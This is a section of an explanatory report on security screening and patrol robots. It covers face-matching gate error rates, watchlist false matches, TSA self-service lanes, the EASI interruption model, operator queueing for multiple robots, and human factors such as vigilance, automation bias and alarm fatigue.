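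### How many travellers a gate sends to staff

NIST's one-to-one test now covers more than 350 algorithms. In the March 2026 update, an algorithm ranked 112th had a false non-match rate of 1.08% at a threshold allowing one false match in a million comparisons, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Biometric Update reported in 2020 that the best algorithms already had false non-match rates of 0.25% to 0.35% on high-quality photographs.

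Suppose 20,000 genuine travellers use a row of gates each day, and an officer needs two minutes to check each person whom a gate refers. The 5% rate in the last row is an invented figure for a site with bad lighting or badly placed cameras:

| False non-match rate | Travellers referred per day | Officer time per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1.08% | 216 | 7 hours 12 minutes |
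| 5% | 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes |

At the middle rate, one officer could do the work if travellers arrived evenly over a long day. If a tenth of them arrived in the busiest hour, the gates would refer about 22 people in that hour, or one every three minutes. The actual number would be higher because gates also refer people whose passports they cannot read.

Nearly all of these referrals would be false alarms. If two impostors a day tried the gates and the gates stopped both, officers would see about 108 genuine travellers for each impostor.

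Laboratory error rates also depend on how current the software is. In a slide presentation, NIST's Grother shows large reductions in false rejections for one developer's algorithms between 2017 and 2026, and warns of the risk of using legacy algorithms. An airport that never updates its gate's software would keep the old error rate.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A face-matching algorithm's average error rate can hide large differences between demographic groups. In a 2019 report, NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False non-match rates varied less, often by a factor of less than three. Many of those algorithms are now out of date, so the figures cannot be applied to a particular gate in 2026, but NIST still measures both differences.

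The two errors have different causes, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. False non-matches depend heavily on picture quality. Dark-skinned faces can be hard to recognise in too little light, and fair-skinned faces in too much. A camera fixed at one height photographs very tall or short people from a bad angle. An airport can fix much of this with better lighting and a camera that adjusts to each person's height.

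False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. This can happen when the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group, so that it scores different people in that group as too similar. The airport would then need a better algorithm or a different threshold, because better lighting won't help.

NIST bases its table of false matches on comparisons between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. This is a sensible test for a border because an impostor would probably choose the passport of someone similar. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that three comparisons in 100,000 produce a false match overall. If one group's rate were ten times as high, an impostor from that group would get past the face check about once in 3,300 attempts, rather than once in 33,000.

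Genuine travellers would notice a threefold difference in false non-matches much more. At a rate of 1.08%, a gate refers about one genuine traveller in 93. At three times that rate, it refers about one in 31, and a frequent flyer in the group with the higher rate would soon come to expect referrals.

Some developers report much smaller gaps. Paravision says in *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* that its algorithm kept false non-matches below 0.65% for every demographic group in NIST's June 2023 test, with the threshold set at one false match in 100,000. This is a vendor's account of an independent test, and it covers the algorithm rather than the cameras and lighting at any airport.

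### Why longer lists produce more false matches

Each name on a list gives the software another chance to make a mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that someone who is not on the list will match at least one person on it is:

chance of a false match = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^(number of people on the list)

With a false match rate of one in 100,000, this gives:

| People on the list | Chance of a false match |
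|---|---|
| 1 (a passport gate) | 0.001% |
| 300 (passengers on a flight) | 0.3% |
| 10,000 (a watchlist) | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 (a large database) | Almost 100% |

An algorithm that works well at a gate could therefore be useless for searching a large database at the same threshold. If 20,000 people a day walked past a camera linked to the 10,000-person watchlist, about 1,900 would trigger false alarms. Lowering the false match rate to one in a million would reduce the false alarms to about 200, but the system would miss more of the people on the list.

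The formula is approximate because, as NIST notes, some algorithms do not search a list by making separate one-to-one comparisons. NIST also warns that group differences grow in one-to-many searches if both the list and the people passing the camera include members of the affected group.

The harm from a false match depends on what people do next. A traveller at a gate usually loses a few minutes, whereas a false match in a police search can lead to an arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026. In one case, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking and detained her for 11 hours, even though they had surveillance footage showing that the suspect was not pregnant.

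### When the gates stop working

A working face-matching gate refers a small share of travellers to staff, but when it breaks, officers usually have to check everyone's passport by hand. Whether this works depends on how many officers the airport has kept.

Suppose ten gates each process a traveller every 20 seconds, or 1,800 an hour in total, while four officers deal with referrals. If the gates fail, the officers, taking a minute per passport, can check 240 travellers an hour. If 1,200 travellers arrive in the next hour, 960 will still be waiting when it ends. The officers would need four more hours to clear the queue, even if nobody else arrived. Queues would be longest at airports that had used the gates to cut staff.

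Shared databases can spread a failure to many checkpoints. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, records face images and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the EU. A broken camera closes one gate, but a fault in the central system could disrupt crossings in several countries at once. Without a connection, officers can still inspect passports but cannot search the central records, and someone would have to enter the missing records later.

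The designer of a gate must also choose its safe state, which is whether it opens or stays shut when something fails. A border gate that stays shut during a power cut keeps impostors out but could trap people in a fire. Opening it instead lets people escape but leaves the entrance unguarded, so the site needs staff who can get there quickly.

### Self-service screening in Las Vegas

In March 2024, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing lanes where passengers did much of the screening themselves. The prototype took over two lanes at Harry Reid International Airport and was initially open from 5:30 a.m. to 1:30 p.m., according to Fortune (2024). Only members of PreCheck, the TSA's programme for travellers it has vetted in advance, could use it.

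An officer checked the passenger's identity. The passenger then followed instructions on a video monitor, placed belongings on an automated conveyor and walked through a glass body scanner. Travel News' *US airport tests self-service security scanner* (2024) adds that passengers could call an officer remotely.

If the body scanner raised an alarm, the system alerted the passenger directly, so someone who had forgotten a phone in a pocket could remove it without an officer's help. Automated exit doors opened once the passenger was cleared. The machine therefore took over part of assessment as well as detection. Officers remained nearby to help passengers, enforce the rules and carry out any pat-down. The TSA's announcement does not specify who reviewed the X-ray images of the bags.

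Letting passengers resolve alarms could save a lot of work. US checkpoints screen an average of 2.5 million people a day, according to Airport Improvement's *Harry Reid Int'l Tests Self-Service Checkpoint*, so avoiding a pat-down for 1% of them would mean 25,000 fewer pat-downs a day.

But repeated scans also give a passenger with a weapon more chances to get through. Suppose the scanner detects a hidden item 90% of the time, and the passenger can try three times without removing it. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one scan misses the item is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% for a single scan. The real increase would probably be smaller because an item the scanner detects once is likely to trigger it again. Limiting attempts would reduce the risk, as would calling an officer whenever an alarm disappears even though the passenger hasn't removed anything.

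The TSA planned to collect data on the system's performance, cybersecurity and use by passengers and officers, and to study the results before announcing a timetable for other lanes or airports (TSA, 2024). The prototype had passed laboratory tests, but the launch announcement included no detection rate, false alarm rate or number of passengers per hour. Even good results from Las Vegas would need checking elsewhere, because PreCheck members are vetted volunteers who may know the screening rules better than most travellers.

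## How much time there is to decide and how many machines one person can watch

A border gate can keep a traveller waiting while an officer looks at the passport. An intruder on a patrol route does not wait, so whoever assesses the alarm has to finish early enough for guards to arrive before the harm is done. The seconds available for assessing an alarm and sending someone are the time budget:

time budget = time the intruder still needs − time the responders need to get there

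Suppose an intruder needs another 240 seconds to reach a transformer and damage it, and the nearest guards need 150 seconds to get there. The operator then has 90 seconds to look at the alarm, decide that it is real and call the guards.

The time to decide is counted from the alarm, which may come well after the intruder arrives. If the robot notices the same intruder a minute later, the intruder needs only 180 more seconds and the operator has 30 seconds to decide. For the same reason, a fence that takes two minutes to cut adds no time to decide if the first sensor is behind it, while a locked door beyond the sensor adds however long it takes to break.

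Late detection also lowers the value of a patrol. In the storage-yard example, an hourly robot encounters one in six of the ten-minute intrusions. If the guards need 150 seconds and the operator needs 45, only a pass in the first six minutes and 45 seconds leaves time to stop the intruder, and the chance of that is about one in nine.

### A formula for catching the intruder in time

How long intruders and guards take varies, and most sites have more than one sensor. In the 1970s, Sandia Laboratories, a US government laboratory, developed Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), a method for nuclear sites that accounts for both. *Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978) sets out the mathematics, and Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook on physical protection restates it in an appendix, *EASI Model*.

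The analyst first lists the intruder's tasks in order, such as climbing the fence and breaking the door, and notes which sensors the intruder passes on the way. For three sensors, the probability of interruption is:

P(I) = P(A₁) × P(R|A₁) + [1 − P(A₁)] × P(A₂) × P(R|A₂) + [1 − P(A₁)] × [1 − P(A₂)] × P(A₃) × P(R|A₃)

- **P(I)** is the probability that guards reach the intruder before the last task is complete.
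- **P(A₁)** is the probability that the first sensor's alarm reaches the guards. It equals P(D), the chance that the sensor detects the intruder, times P(C), the chance that the message gets through.
- **P(R|A₁)** is the probability that the guards arrive in time, given that alarm.
- **1 − P(A₁)** is the probability that the first alarm failed, so that everything depends on the later ones.

EASI approximates the chance of arriving in time as:

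P(R|A) ≈ e^(1.7μ/σ) ÷ (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ))

Here μ is the average time to spare, which is the intruder's average remaining time minus the guards' average response time. The spread, σ, is the square root of the sum of the two times' variances. The formula assumes that both times follow a normal distribution and don't affect each other.

In Sasser's example, a saboteur climbs a fence, crosses a yard under a camera, breaks through an exterior door, walks down a hallway and breaks through an interior door to reach a vital component. The guards take four minutes on average to respond, and each message has a 90% chance of getting through.

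| Sensor | Chance of detection | Intruder's remaining time | Time to spare | Chance that guards arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard camera | 30% | 7.6 min | 3.6 min | Almost 100% |
| Exterior door | 97% | 3.6 min | −0.4 min | 13% |
| Interior door | 97% | 0.1 min | −3.9 min | Almost 0% |

The probability of interruption is only 35%. Two of the three sensors almost never miss an intruder, but their alarms come too late. The camera misses most intruders but provides more than three-quarters of the protection, because it is the only sensor that gives the guards enough time to respond.

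Improving the right part of the system greatly increases the probability of interruption. In *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, Bennett and Sasser (1978) raised the camera's chance of detection from 30% to 80% in the same example, which increased the probability of interruption to 75%. Sasser calculated that a hallway barrier that closed when the exterior door's alarm went off could increase it to close to 90% if the barrier held the saboteur for about two minutes.

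A patrol robot would be a poor replacement for the camera. The saboteur is in the yard for two minutes, so a robot that passes once an hour has a one-in-30 chance of passing during that time. Even if the robot recognised every intruder it met, replacing the camera with it would lower the probability of interruption from 35% to about 14%.

The formula has no separate term for assessment, so a site has to count the operator's time as part of the response. With a three-minute response, the example gives about 87%. If the guards wait one more minute while an operator studies the video, the figure falls to 35%.

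The time budget is therefore less exact than a single number suggests. In the transformer example, suppose the time to spare has a standard deviation of 50 seconds. Guards who leave at once arrive in time in about 96% of cases. That falls to about 82% if the operator takes 45 seconds to decide, and to 50% if the operator takes 90 seconds.

EASI estimates the chance of interruption only for the path it is given. In Sasser's example, an intruder who avoided the camera would face an 11% chance of interruption instead of 35%. EASI also assumes that the guards can at least delay the intruder until help comes, and that each alarm has an independent chance of getting a message through. With a two-minute response, Bennett and Sasser's result is 91%, slightly more than the 90% chance that any one message arrives. If messages failed because a dead radio link blocked every alarm, the true figure could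 not exceed 90%.

### Twenty robots and one operator

So far the operator has had only one alarm to deal with. Suppose instead that one person is responsible for 20 robots, each robot raises two alarms an hour, and an assessment takes 45 seconds on average.

Researchers who study human-robot teams call the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out. A common formula is:

fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time per interaction) + 1

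Each robot here can be left alone for 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) between alarms. The formula gives 1,800 ÷ 45 + 1 = 41 robots, so 20 looks well within one person's capacity.

But an operator watching 41 robots would be busy every second of the shift, and could keep up only if each alarm arrived just as the operator finished the last. Real alarms sometimes arrive together and sometimes leave the operator idle, and idle time at ten o'clock cannot be used to handle an alarm that arrives at eleven.

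Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, takes this into account. The simplest model assumes that alarms arrive at random, independently of each other, and that the operator deals with them in order. Assessment times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. If an alarm is late when the operator has not finished with it after 90 seconds, then:

share of late alarms = e^(−90 × (1/45 − alarms per second))

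Twenty robots raise 40 alarms an hour, or one every 90 seconds. The exponent is −90 × (1/45 − 1/90) = −1, and e^(−1) is about 37%.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average time until an alarm is dealt with | Late alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no queue | – | 45 s | 13.5% |
| 10 | 25% | 60 s | 22% |
| 20 | 50% | 90 s | 37% |
| 30 | 75% | 180 s | 61% |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

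An operator with 20 robots is idle half the time but answers more than a third of alarms too late. A manager who looked only at workload might well conclude that the operator could watch more robots.

At least 13.5% of alarms would be late however few robots the operator watched, because some assessments take more than 90 seconds even when no other alarm is waiting. To keep late alarms under 20%, the operator could watch at most seven robots.

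The model probably overstates how many alarms are late, because assessment times are unlikely to vary as much as it assumes. If every assessment took exactly 45 seconds, an alarm arriving at an empty queue would never be late, but with 20 robots about 18% of alarms still would be. In other ways the model is too favourable, because it assumes that the operator never takes a break, writes a report or answers the telephone, and that every judgement is correct.

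It also leaves out robots that need help for other reasons. In the earlier example of safety stops, each robot took an hour of an operator's time a day. Twenty such robots would need 20 hours a day on top of the 12 spent on alarms, a total of 32 hours, while keeping one person on duty around the clock provides only 24.

Small changes in average assessment time have a large effect on the share of late alarms. With 20 robots, cutting the average from 45 to 30 seconds reduces that share from 37% to 13.5%, while increasing it to 60 seconds raises the share to 61%. Halving the number of alarms per robot has the same effect as halving the number of robots. Since nearly all alarms on a quiet site are false, better detection software can shorten the queue without anyone working faster.

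A site can also increase the time budget with a barrier. If it holds the intruder for another minute after the alarm, the operator has 150 seconds and late alarms fall to 19%. Adding a second operator instead lowers the figure to about 15% if the two share all 20 robots and whoever is free takes the next alarm. If each watches a separate group of ten, 22% are late, because one operator may be idle while alarms wait for the other.

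### Bursts, video delay and lost context

Alarms on a site often have a common cause. A storm can shake fences along the whole perimeter, and a delivery lorry can set off one robot after another. If five alarms arrive at once and the operator takes them in order, then under the same assumptions the first has a 13.5% chance of being late, the third 68% and the fifth 95%. On average, three of the five will be late, even if no others arrive that hour. An average of 40 alarms an hour is therefore a poor guide to the worst ten minutes, when an intruder's alarm may be in the middle of the queue.

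Video delay adds time to each assessment. Asylon connects its DroneDog robots to its remote centre over the mobile network. A company profile published by Austin Startups lists a delay of less than half a second as a requirement, not a measurement. Half a second hardly matters if the operator only watches a clip, but it matters more if the operator steers the robot or its camera and has to wait after each movement to see the result. Ten movements with a half-second delay add five seconds, and with a 1.5-second delay they add 15. In the queue example, 15 extra seconds per alarm can raise the share of late alarms from 37% to 61%.

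The operator also needs time to understand the scene. An alarm from robot 14 means little until they know where the robot is, which way it is facing and who should be there at that hour. If a second alarm interrupts the first, they have to work out where they were when they return to it. In three task-switching experiments, reported in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis found that longer and more demanding interruptions made people slower to resume what they had been doing. The task was not alarm assessment, so the delays cannot simply go into the queue model, but they suggest that switching to a second alarm delays the first by more than the time spent on the second.

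### Watching from a remote centre

Few sites have enough robots to justify a full-time operator. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A supplier can spread this cost by watching many customers' robots from one place.

Asylon's *Robotic Security Operations Center* describes the company's centre of that name, where licensed drone pilots and robot operators work day and night, monitoring missions, piloting machines remotely and responding to incidents. At a bank described by ASIS International, the robots and drones stay on the bank's campus while operators watch them from this centre.

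The remote operator usually cannot stop an intruder and has to pass the alarm to someone on site. ASIS International reports one case in which a woman chased a DroneDog and then tried to take spools of copper cable. An operator watching the robot's video alerted the site's guards, who began to respond, and she fled without the cable. The remote centre worked as intended, but one success with no recorded times does not show how quickly its operators usually respond.

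At Bayer's site in Hawaii, Asylon's operators report events to guards on site or to Bayer's own security control room, according to Boston Dynamics. The events have ranged from nearby forest fires to wild boar damaging the property. Reporting to a second control room brings in people who know the site but adds a handover. A 20-second handover would leave the operator in the transformer example 70 seconds instead of 90, and with 20 robots the share of late alarms would rise from 37% to 46%.

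Asylon says its system can dispatch a drone or ground robot to check an alarm "before a human ever has to act". This gives the operator a closer view, but the robot takes time to arrive. A robot 60 metres away, moving at 1.5 metres per second, needs 40 seconds, so an operator who waits for its pictures has only 50 of the 90 seconds left. The site could send guards at the same time and call them back if the alarm proved false, but this would be impractical 40 times an hour.

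Pooling many sites should shorten the wait, for the same reason that two operators do better with a shared queue. The advantage shrinks when one storm or network fault affects several customers at once. Operators who cover many sites will know each one less well, so they may need longer to interpret a picture.

Asylon's description of the centre does not give the number of robots per operator. Asylon's *Easily Launch a Security Robotics Program* states that one of the company's aviation waivers makes the centre's analyst the pilot in command of the drone. An analyst responsible for a flight presumably has less attention for ground robots.

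A buyer who is offered a ratio of robots to staff should ask whether it is per operator on duty or per employee. Twenty robots per operator on duty is fewer than five per employee, because the supplier needs more than four employees to keep one operator on duty across every shift. The buyer would also need to know how many alarms each robot raises and what share of them the centre answers within the site's own time budget.

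### Supervision ratios in a plan for oil sites

*Optimized Human-Robot Co-Dispatch Planning for Petro-Site Surveillance under Varying Criticalities* (Khatim and Arief, 2026) uses such ratios in a planning model to find the lowest-cost combination of where to build command centres, how large to make them and how many people and robots to base at each. Every oil site must have full coverage from a centre close enough to respond in time, which means within five minutes for the most critical sites. Each centre must also have enough people to supervise its robots.

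The researchers used real geography from the Dhahran area of Saudi Arabia and partly invented data on costs and security needs. They tested 15 possible locations for command centres and 50 sites to protect, under three scenarios:

| Scenario | Most robots allowed per person | Robots | People | Robots per person in the solution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3 | 207 | 149 | 1.4 | $692,450 |
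| Balanced | 5 | 229 | 127 | 1.8 | $610,175 |
| Future | 10 | 256 | 98 | 2.6 | $508,000 |

Costs fall by 27% from the first scenario to the last. Khatim and Arief attribute the saving to raising the supervision limit from three robots per person to ten, but their results give little support for this. Even in the conservative scenario, the plan has 1.4 robots per person overall, less than half the limit. The limit might still affect an individual centre, but the plan as a whole has far more people than supervision requires.

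Two other changes probably explain most of the saving. In the future scenario, robots are 20% cheaper and people must do a smaller share of each site's work. To isolate the effect of supervision, the researchers would have to change only the ratio.

The study's figures are also not entirely consistent. The model's equations require at least one robot or person for each unit of security work, and the study puts the total at about 430 units, but the conservative solution has only 356 robots and people.

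The ratios of 1:3, 1:5 and 1:10 are assumptions, so the study cannot show that one person can safely supervise ten robots. Its response limit covers travel from the command centre to the site but not the time needed to assess an alarm. Khatim and Arief describe the ratio as a deliberate simplification that leaves out mental workload and trust. In the queue example, 22% of alarms were late with ten robots per operator, compared with 16% with three. A planner could account for that difference by setting a maximum share of late alarms for each site and calculating the ratio from it.

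### A video tool designed with police officers

Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, examined what an operator has to look at. Five police professionals first helped them choose 38 kinds of event that a patrol robot should report, from arson to a propped-open door. The officers said it was already hard to follow several cameras. One could put four videos on screen at once but said he couldn't "fully make sense of each one".

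The researchers then drove a robot along ten routes on a university campus, once by day and once by night, while 22 actors staged incidents. They recorded the routes one at a time and treated the videos as if ten robots had been patrolling at the same time.

Their tool shows the videos alongside a shared map and timeline. A vision-language model flags possible incidents, and each flag appears as a card with a picture, a description, the model's reason for the flag and its stated confidence. This could shorten assessment, since an officer can check the picture and location without watching the whole clip. Officers also asked for robots to have names such as "North Plaza" instead of numbers, so they wouldn't have to remember where each one was.

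Zhou and colleagues tested the software on 470 minutes of video, divided into overlapping 30-second segments. It flagged 66% of the segments that contained an incident, and 47% of its flags were correct. That is roughly 35 false flags per hour of video, with about 27 by day and 44 by night.

At 45 seconds each, false alarms from two robots would occupy an operator for more than 52 minutes of every hour. The real burden could be much lower, because neighbouring segments may show the same event and six of the nine officers who later tried the tool said they could dismiss many false alarms at a glance. But even at five seconds each, false alarms alone from 20 robots would take up 58 minutes of every hour.

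The researchers accepted these false alarms to miss fewer incidents. The standard version of the language model, Gemini 2.0, raised about eight false flags an hour but found 36% of the incident segments. The modified version found about 115 more segments and raised about 220 more false flags, or about two for each extra segment. Zhou and colleagues argue that officers can filter out false alarms, whereas nobody responds to a missed incident. Their argument is reasonable for someone reviewing recordings after a crime. During a live patrol, though, extra flags can also cause failures, because an operator who is busy with false alarms may reach the real one too late.

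Nine police professionals from five departments, some of whom had helped design the tool, then tried it in sessions of 75 to 120 minutes. They looked for a reported fight on a bridge, reviewed a shift's flagged events and searched for suspects and vehicles by description. All nine completed the tasks without help and said the tool reduced their workload compared with watching everything. The researchers did not compare them with officers using ordinary video software, so the reduction is only the participants' impression.

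The tool also sorts events by urgency, which could get serious alarms answered sooner. If a real intruder's alarm always went to the front of the queue and interrupted the operator's current task, the chance of a late answer in the queue example would fall from 37% to 13.5%. That improvement depends on the software classifying the event correctly. The study's list puts trespassing in the second-highest of four categories and loitering in the lowest, so an intruder who stands beside a fence before climbing it could be put at the back of the queue.

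Zhou and colleagues did not test their conclusion that such tools can enable one operator to supervise several robots effectively. In their study, a person drove the robot by remote control and the officers saw only recordings. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine how officers would divide their attention between live robots and the screen. Researchers could test the conclusion directly by giving officers live video from different numbers of robots, staging incidents without warning and recording how many the officers answered within the time budget.

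## How well people judge the machine's alarms

The queue calculations for remote operators assumed that an operator who reaches an alarm in time judges it correctly. Real operators dismiss some genuine alarms and act on some false ones. When a response depends on both the machine and the operator, their success rates multiply:

share of threats acted on = machine's hit rate × share of real alarms the operator accepts

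If a detector catches 95% of threats and its operator accepts 80% of the real alarms, they act on 76% of threats. Long watches, rare threats, too much trust in the machine and too many false alarms can make an operator's judgement worse. Much of the best evidence comes from airport screeners, and none of the experiments described here tested operators of patrol robots.

### Attention over a long watch

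The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed faint signals late in a watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three.

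EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image viewing. A screener's work differs from Mackworth's test because each image requires a decision. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on Task and Task Load in Visual Inspection*, tested longer sessions at an international airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. The hit rate stayed stable over the hour when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, screeners inspected images faster as the session went on and missed more threats.

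An operator who watches live video of an empty yard has a job closer to that of Mackworth's subjects. Software that raises alarms removes much of this watching, but the operator then depends on it to detect the intruder. When a storm sets off one alarm after another, the operator's job is more like that of the busy screeners.

### Threats that almost never appear

People miss more threats when threats are rare, even when they have just started work. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched images for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

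Trained staff also miss more threats when threats are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, tested 125 new American screeners in five rounds of simulated bags. In the fourth round, half the bags contained a threat and the screeners received feedback on their answers. In the other rounds, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat. The screeners detected threats better in the fourth round than in the earlier ones, and they still did better in the fifth round than in the first three. A short period of practice with many threats may therefore help, but the experiment could not show how long the benefit would last.

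People who rarely see a threat seem to demand stronger evidence before they reject a bag, as a detector does when someone raises its alarm threshold. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, report that rare threats lower both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Earlier experiments found that the two rates moved together roughly as follows:

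z(hit rate) = a + 0.6 × z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and a is the person's ability to tell threats from harmless items. A screener with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% has an a of about 2.05. If rare threats make the screener so reluctant to report a threat that the false alarm rate falls to 1%, the hit rate drops to about 74%, although the screener's ability has not changed.

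Sterchi and colleagues tested this relationship with working screeners. They asked 31 of them to be more willing to reject bags, and the results fitted the 0.6 in the formula. Eye tracking suggested that the instruction changed the screeners' decisions rather than how well they searched the image. A second experiment, in which 124 screeners rated their confidence, gave a figure of 0.5.

When people view only the images that trigger alarms, they see threats more often, but threats are still rare. In the earlier example with one banned item per 1,000 bags, one flagged image in 205 contained a banned item. That rate, about 0.5%, is lower than the 1% at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of threats. The patrol operator who received 105 false alarms for each real one would see real threats in almost 1% of alarms.

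### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead someone to act on a false alarm or to overlook a threat because the machine raised no alarm. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated the second error in students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. When a computer aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the same events among students who worked without it.

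Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students. Everyone examined 265 X-ray images, half of which contained a gun or knife. Half of each group could use software that either warned of a weapon somewhere in the bag or drew a red frame around the suspect item, and they could switch it off. The software was 75% reliable. It never missed a weapon, but it flagged some harmless bags and sometimes framed the wrong object in a bag with a weapon. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

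The researchers measured performance with d′, a score that combines the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The software clearly helped the students, raising their score from 1.15 to 1.49, but the screeners' score hardly changed, at 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it. Converting the averages for each group back into percentages gives approximately these results:

| | Hit rate without software | Hit rate with software | False alarm rate without software | False alarm rate with software |
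|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 76% | 84% | 6% | 9% |
| Students | 48% | 67% | 11% | 15% |

With the software, the screeners found more weapons but also rejected more harmless bags. The paper's discussion section describes fewer weapons found and fewer false alarms, which contradicts the paper's own figures.

Much of the screeners' gain probably came from rejecting bags more readily. If the 0.5 from Sterchi and colleagues applies here, that change alone would have raised their hit rate from 76% to about 80%. The other four percentage points could be real help from the software or chance, since each group had only 15 screeners.

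Screeners agreed with 76% of the software's alarms and 96% of its clearances, compared with 58% and 88% for students. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experience helped screeners judge how reliable the software was. But people can agree with a machine without relying on it. Screeners who never looked at the software's output would still have agreed with roughly 65% of its alarms, because they would have found most of the weapons themselves. They would also have agreed with about 94% of its clearances.

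Screeners in this experiment could also safely trust a clearance, because the software never missed a weapon. The results therefore can't show whether screeners would overlook a knife that the software failed to flag. The students' behavior in the flight task suggests they might, but testing this would require software that sometimes misses weapons.

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Automation in Airport Security X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) tested automated explosives detection with screeners at two airports. Experienced screeners already detected complete bombs well, so the software improved only their detection of bare explosives, which lack parts such as wires and a detonator. Screeners with less than a year's experience became better at detecting both.

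In these experiments, detection was better when every alarm automatically sent the bag for further checks than when a screener could cancel the alarm after looking at the image. The automatic rule caused slightly more false alarms, but human review made the system less secure because screeners cancelled some real alarms. The EU rules for cabin bags avoid this problem for explosives alarms but not for weapon alarms from APID software.

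### Ignoring alarms after many false ones

Repeated false alarms can lead people to stop responding. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding manual task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were real.

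Answering alarms at the same rate as they turn out to be real works badly, though it may feel reasonable. If a quarter of alarms are real and someone answers a quarter of all alarms at random, they will miss about three-quarters of the real ones. An operator who did the same at a site where fewer than 1% of alarms were real would ignore almost every intruder.

The effect does not always occur. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined nearly 500 warnings to air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Almost half the warnings were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings did not respond less often. One likely reason is that controllers could check the aircraft on their radar, while the students had little information except how often earlier alarms had been real.

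A site can similarly make its alarms easier to check, for instance by sending each one with a picture and a location. It can also reduce false alarms, even if the detector then misses more intruders. Suppose the detector and operator together act on 76% of threats, and the operator rejects some real alarms because so many others are false. If a higher threshold cuts the detector's hit rate to 80% but the operator then accepts 98% of its real alarms, the share of threats acted on rises slightly to 78%. These acceptance rates are invented, and a site would need to measure its own before choosing a threshold.

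### Fictional threats in real bags

Many airports use threat image projection (TIP) to counter the effects of threats being rare. The system inserts a recorded X-ray of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, then the system records the answer and gives feedback. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and the airport learns how many they find. At many European airports, screeners whose TIP hit rate is too low must take extra training and pass a test before they resume screening.

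The measurement is useful only if the fictional threats look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 TIP images from a European airport, with at least 12 screeners rating each image. After adjusting for the number of missed threats in the sample, the study found that 34% of TIP images looked unrealistic.

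In some images, the threat was in an impossible position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe. In others, it was at an odd angle or in a place where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Screeners rated 65% of images unrealistic when the system placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it placed the threat inside a bag. An inserted threat is harder to notice in a full bag because it is often impossible to tell which object lies above another.

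The airport's screeners found 88% of all fictional threats. If they found every threat in the unrealistic images, they found only about 82% of those in the realistic ones:

(0.88 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.82

This is the largest difference consistent with the two figures, so the true one is probably smaller. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that TIP still works for comparing screeners, because those who do well on it also tend to do well on a certification test. It is less reliable as an estimate of how many real threats an airport would catch. The images came from conventional single-view machines, and newer CT scanners could help the system place threats more believably.

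An equivalent for patrol-robot operators would insert a recorded intruder into live video and raise an alarm. After the operator decided what to do, the system would have to reveal that the intruder was fictional before any guard or police officer set off. Making the image believable would be harder than with a bag, because the intruder would have to cast the right shadow, disappear behind the right objects and change size as the robot moved. If the robot also had a thermal camera, the intruder would have to appear there too.

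If the system added two fictional alarms an hour to the 40 that one operator receives from 20 robots, the share of late alarms in the earlier queue example would rise from 37% to about 39%. A 40-hour week would provide 80 tests, enough to measure an 88% hit rate to within about seven percentage points.

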